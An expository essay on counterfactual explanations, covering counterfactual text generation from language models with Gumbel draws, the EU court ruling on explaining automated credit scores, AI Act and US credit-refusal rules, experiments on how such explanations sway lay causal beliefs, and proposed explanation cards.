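| Random numbers: fine, dull | Sums before | Word before | Sums after | Word after |
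|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.39, −0.72 | fine | −0.30, −0.16 | dull |
| 1.5, 0.2 | 0.99, −0.72 | fine | 0.30, −0.16 | fine |

Half of the draws that first gave "fine" still give "fine" after the change. A draw that first gave "dull" always gives "dull" again, because the change makes that word more likely. With fresh draws, the chance of "fine" would be 30% whatever the model wrote the first time. We use fresh draws to find out what the model tends to write with the new prompt (the second-level question), and reuse the old draws to find out what it would have written in this particular text (the counterfactual question).

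Usually nobody has stored the random numbers, but the text contains information about them. Ravfogel and colleagues recover possible values in these steps:

1. Run the original model over the text to get the scores at each position.
2. Draw a value for the winning sum and assign it to the word that actually appears.
3. Draw a sum for every other word, allowing only values below the winning one.
4. Subtract the scores from the sums to get the random numbers.
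5. Run the changed model with these numbers, and use new ones if its text is longer than the original.

Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GPT2-XL, an older language model, after altering its weights to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the unaltered model had placed the museum in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a sentence about the museum's foundation in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one about its foundation in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The researchers attribute such changes to side effects of the alteration or to spurious associations in the model. But each word a language model writes affects the words after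 it, so the model may have written "Pope Hadrian" because it had already written "Rome". Whether that change counts as an error depends on whether the goal was to change only the city or to let the model write the sentence again.

The counterfactual also depends on the assumption that the words come from Gumbel draws. Imagine a program that instead draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "fine" if the number is below 0.6 with the old prompt or above 0.7 with the new one. The probabilities of "fine" are still 60% and 30%, but every "fine" would have become "dull". We could not learn from any number of outputs whether a program uses this method or Gumbel draws, just as the perfect drug trial could not show whether one patient would have lived. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel assumption mainly by pointing out that psychologists have long used similar models of how people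 choose.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives another reason. With Gumbel draws, a word that has become more likely relative to its competitors stays in place, so a text doesn't change without cause. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the original word more likely than fresh draws would, as with "fine", which has a 50% chance instead of 30%. This keeps the two texts similar, but it can preserve a word that doesn't suit the new context.

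*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing and uses the recovered numbers to control how closely a new text resembles the old one. But a student doesn't choose words by adding random numbers to a language model's scores. The recovered numbers describe how the model could have produced her essay, so we can't use them to infer what she would have written herself.

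## A refused phone contract: what the law asks for and what people infer

Researchers who rewrite a text can decide beforehand which of the two counterfactuals they want. A customer refused a phone contract gets whatever explanation the law requires the company to give, and has to work out for herself what follows from it.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had run an automated check and rated her as not creditworthy enough. She tried to find out why, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court had to decide what that means.

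The agency had given the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that she couldn't understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna refused to enforce that decision, saying the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. An expert advised the Vienna court that the agency should give her her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

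The judges in Luxembourg said that an explanation has to set out the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. In their view, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

### A model counterfactual in a judgment

The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

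This is a model counterfactual, though the Court doesn't use the word "counterfactual". The personal data taken into account are the inputs, and the result is what the calculation returns, such as a credit profile, which is the judgment's example. The agency can find the answer by changing an entry and running its program again.

Such a counterfactual suits the right's purpose, which the Court says is mainly to let people comment on a decision and contest it. The expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of her data. She can do little about most of these, but if changing only the entry for sex would have changed her score, she might have a reason to complain.

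The suggestion permits this kind of explanation but does not require it, and it leaves open which variations the agency should report. It also concerns the agency's result, not the phone company's decision. To learn whether a higher score would have got her the contract, CK would also need to know what score the company required.

Another problem was that the score she received indicated very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal indicated the opposite. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the agency rated her age at 9 out of 10 and her address at 3, and that the phone company required an average of 5. With equal weights, she scores 6 and passes. If the real calculation gave her address four times the weight of her age, she scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 and fails. An address rating of 4 would have raised this to 5. Someone using equal weights would find nothing that needed to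 change. The Court held that the agency must explain how it obtained the actual result, so a counterfactual has to come from the model used to make the decision.

The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making such a claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

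### Explanations when a person decides

The EU has since added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of its AI Act. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), it covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then clearly explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

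It is unclear how useful Article 86 is in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems apply to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Article 86 isn't in those sections, so it appears to be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no stand-alone system counts as one until the definition applies.

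Article 86 can cover decisions that aren't fully automated, and a model counterfactual shows less about these. If an employee looks at a score and then decides, the company can rerun the program with a higher income to see how the score changes. But whether the decision would have changed depends on how the employee would have responded to the new score, which rerunning the program can't show.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

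*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the US rules on credit refusals as they stood in 2019. A lender had to state the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. Typical reasons were "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender didn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

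Official guidance suggested two ways to find the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first uses the average of people who only just passed, and the second uses the average of all applicants. If the total score is the sum of the points, the second method ranks the factors by their marginal Shapley values.

The principal reason and the nearest counterfactual can name different factors. In this invented example, the applicant needs 70 points and has 65.

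| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Time in present job | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The principal reason is her payment record. But if each extra 1,000 dollars of income adds a point, the lender could also truthfully write that it would have accepted her with an income figure 5,000 dollars higher. She would need the principal reason to learn what counted most against her, and the counterfactual to learn how close she had come to being accepted. Barocas and colleagues connect the principal reason with procedural justice, which requires people to know what dominated a decision, and the counterfactual with practical guidance for the next attempt.

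### Four hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that both kinds of explanation are useful to applicants only under assumptions that companies rarely state:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The explanation can ignore the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in only one direction, and chooses between just two outcomes.

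They illustrate the first assumption with income and length of employment. The following numbers are invented. A credit agency's score is a person's yearly income in thousands of euros plus twice her years in her present job, and a phone company requires a score of 34. A customer earns €25,000 and has been in her job for two years, so her score is 25 + 4 = 29.

| Change | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
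|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €25,000 | 2 | 29 | refused |
| Income figure to €30,000 | €30,000 | 2 | 34 | accepted |
| New job at €30,000 | €30,000 | 0 | 30 | refused |
| Another year in the same job, with a raise to €28,000 | €28,000 | 3 | 34 | accepted |

The new job would give her exactly the income named in the explanation, but she would still be refused, while a raise of only €3,000 would be enough if she waited for it. In the earlier salary example, one equation was enough to calculate how a raise would change savings. Here, no equation could calculate her time in the job from her income, because both depend on what she does to earn more. The world counterfactual "if your income had been €30,000" has no definite answer until someone specifies how she would have earned it. Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, suggesting that a program could vary income and career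 together to keep the counterfactual realistic.

The second assumption can fail because many methods divide euros and years by their typical spread among applicants. That spread measures how much applicants differ, not how hard a change would be for this customer. Barocas and colleagues point out that if she could get a raise only through six months of gruelling work, and six more months in her job would get her the contract anyway, she would do better to wait.

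The third assumption fails if, for example, a better-paid job would leave her no time to care for a parent. The fourth fails if the agency changes its formula before she reapplies, or if income above some level unexpectedly lowers the score. It also fails if a company can offer worse terms instead of refusing.

A company could try to allow for all this by choosing the most suitable explanation for each customer. But it would then have to collect more information about her life and decide what is good for her, which Barocas and colleagues call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". It could also choose whichever explanation earns it the most money. Giving her several counterfactuals would reduce the company's power to choose but reveal more of the model. In the example, the customer could learn that either €30,000 with two years in the job or €25,000 with four and a half years would be just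 enough. If she knew that the score was a weighted sum of the two, she could work out everyone's decision.

### What people conclude about the world

People who receive a counterfactual about a model may also take it as information about what causes what in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 adults in the UK and Ireland to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, and some are more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse flat.

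The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. Thirty were told nothing about AI. Another 31 read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. The last answer was the measure of causal belief.

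People who had read the counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (P < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary did not clearly differ from those of people who saw only the prediction (P = 0.36). This suggests that the counterfactuals affected what people thought would raise Tom's salary, not just what they associated with a high one. The effect was small, with a person's group accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers (η² = 0.03). It didn't appear for degrees or for working in the public or private sector, which people already rated highly.

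In a second experiment, 271 new participants did the same tasks, and about half of them also read a warning. For those who saw counterfactuals, it explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. Without the warning, the counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone (P = 0.02). The warning weakened the recommendations (P = 0.01), and they no longer clearly differed from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

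The warning doesn't fully correct the problem. In an appendix to their preprint, Tešić and Hahn report that people who read both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave stronger recommendations than people who had heard nothing about AI, whether or not that second group had read a general warning about correlation (P = 0.002 and P < 0.001). Merely learning that an AI system used a factor seems to have made people more willing to recommend it. This part of the result is less certain, however, because the prediction alone had no detectable effect on recommendations in the first experiment.

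The experiments test one mistake, which is to take a counterfactual about a prediction as one about an outcome, such as the higher salary Tom wants. A refused customer, however, usually wants a different prediction. If the system's prediction decided whether Tom got a phone contract, buying an office plant would get him the contract, even though it wouldn't raise his salary. A customer who concluded from the warning that the plant was useless would be wrong. The warning also wouldn't tell her which of her other data would change, which is what she needs to know in the job example.

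*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports four related experiments, but they aren't replications. Participants studied an AI system's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions in new cases. This shows how well people learn to predict a model's decisions, not whether they draw false conclusions about the world.

### Explanation cards

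Günther and colleagues propose that companies attach an *explanation card* to each explanation, with instructions on what the reader can and can't conclude from it. Unlike a general warning, which applies to every model, the card gives the conditions under which that particular explanation holds.

In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. When she reapplies, she will therefore be two years older and earn more, which the bank's advice didn't mention. Her plan will work only if the model behaves sensibly around the recommended point. Let f be the model's score, t the score needed for approval, x₀ her present data and x_C the recommended data. Günther and colleagues define three conditions:

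- *Monotonicity* in a feature means that, starting from any point in a region of approved cases, increasing the feature by any amount still leads to approval.
- *Stability of the counterfactual* means that there is a box around x_C, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which f(x) ≥ t everywhere.
- *Stability around the input* means that there is a box around x₀ in which the model refuses everyone, but would approve each of them after the same change, x_C − x₀.

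They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in a technical sense, meaning roughly that it gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. Either kind of stability makes it informative. The box may still be too small to be useful in practice, so the card has to include its limits.

In the phone example, the nearest counterfactual, an income of €30,000 with two years in the job, isn't stable. It lies exactly on the threshold, so any box around it contains people with slightly lower scores. The agency would have to recommend a slightly higher income, such as €32,000. It could then say that the contract is available to anyone who earns more than €31,000 and has been in their job for more than a year and a half, because even at those limits the score is 31 + 3 = 34. This would tell the customer that she can't count on getting the contract if she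 moves to a new job.

Günther and colleagues made a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. In it, the bank advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this works only if she doesn't also open a checking account. Few people would guess that condition, and someone who visits a bank to open one account might easily open the other. The card also has a warning that changes in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

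They designed another card for doctors who look at Shapley values. In one example, the Shapley values for age increase with patients' age, but the model would predict a lower risk of heart disease for a particular patient if he were older and his other features stayed the same. This can happen because changing his age also changes the Shapley values of his other features. The card therefore adds two lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when a program varies only the age of similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the Shapley values to judge how age affects the prediction.

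Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help developers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that users of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. That article is among the rules postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The researchers leave it to future studies to test whether people misunderstand explanations less often with a card.

### Cards, warnings and causal advice

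A company can produce a card without causal knowledge by running its own model on many inputs, so cards are much easier to provide than advice based on structural equations. The customer supplies the causal knowledge herself when she compares her plans with the limits of the box. She knows better than the agency that a new job would reset her time in employment, though she may be less able to foresee other changes.

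The box gives her a safe region but leaves out some ways to succeed. Staying another year and getting a raise to €28,000 would be enough, but that combination lies outside the box, so the card wouldn't show it. A method that started from possible actions could find it.

The difference is greater when a downstream feature works against the applicant. In an earlier example, a bank required income to exceed expenditure by 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and expenditure of 0.5 would spend half of any raise. A card might guarantee approval for incomes above 1.75 with expenditure below 0.75. No raise can bring her into that region, because any raise that takes her income above 1.75 also takes her expenditure above 0.75. The card correctly shows that spending matters, but only the causal calculation shows that a raise of 1 unit would be enough.

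Neither a card nor causal recourse necessarily prevents gaming. The hospital that screened visitors for Covid could issue a stable card with the condition "no symptoms", and a visitor could meet it by taking a cough suppressant. A plain warning at least addresses the confusion of prediction with outcome, and it takes little effort to add. But when Tešić and Hahn tested one on people, it lowered recommendations for nearly all nine factors, so it may make readers more doubtful about true causes as well as false ones.

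It therefore makes sense for the company to combine a short warning about the outcome with a card about the model. It can add causal advice for actions whose effects it understands well, such as changing jobs. Calculating precise advice from weak causal assumptions would be a bad idea, because an applicant cannot tell a measured savings rate from a guessed one.

### Two notices for one refusal

For the customer with an income of €25,000 and two years in her job, a notice based on the model counterfactual could read:

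> We refused your application because your credit score was 29 and we require 34. We calculated the score from an income of €25,000 and two years in your present job. With an income figure of €30,000 and the same time in your job, the score would have been 34 and we would have accepted you. This describes our calculation. If you earn more in future, your other data may change too, and the result may be different.

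To assert this, the company must know which data the agency used, which model produced the score and what rule turned the score into a refusal. It can check the claim by running the model once. Wachter and colleagues note that such statements require no knowledge of a causal relationship.

A notice based on the world counterfactual has to specify how her income would have risen:

> We would have accepted you if your current employer had raised your salary to €30,000 before you applied. We would still have refused you if you had just started a new job at that salary, because you would have had no time in the job.

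To say this, the company must know everything it needed for the first notice, plus how each event would have changed every input. That is easy here because the score has only two inputs and a new job resets one of them by definition. If the score also included savings, the company would need to know how much of the higher salary this customer would have saved by the time she applied, or at least that no plausible amount would change the decision.

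Neither notice supports a claim that she would have paid her bills if she had earned more, or guarantees that the same score will be enough next year. The company could add such a guarantee without any causal knowledge, since it would only have to keep its own rule and make sure the agency's formula stays the same.
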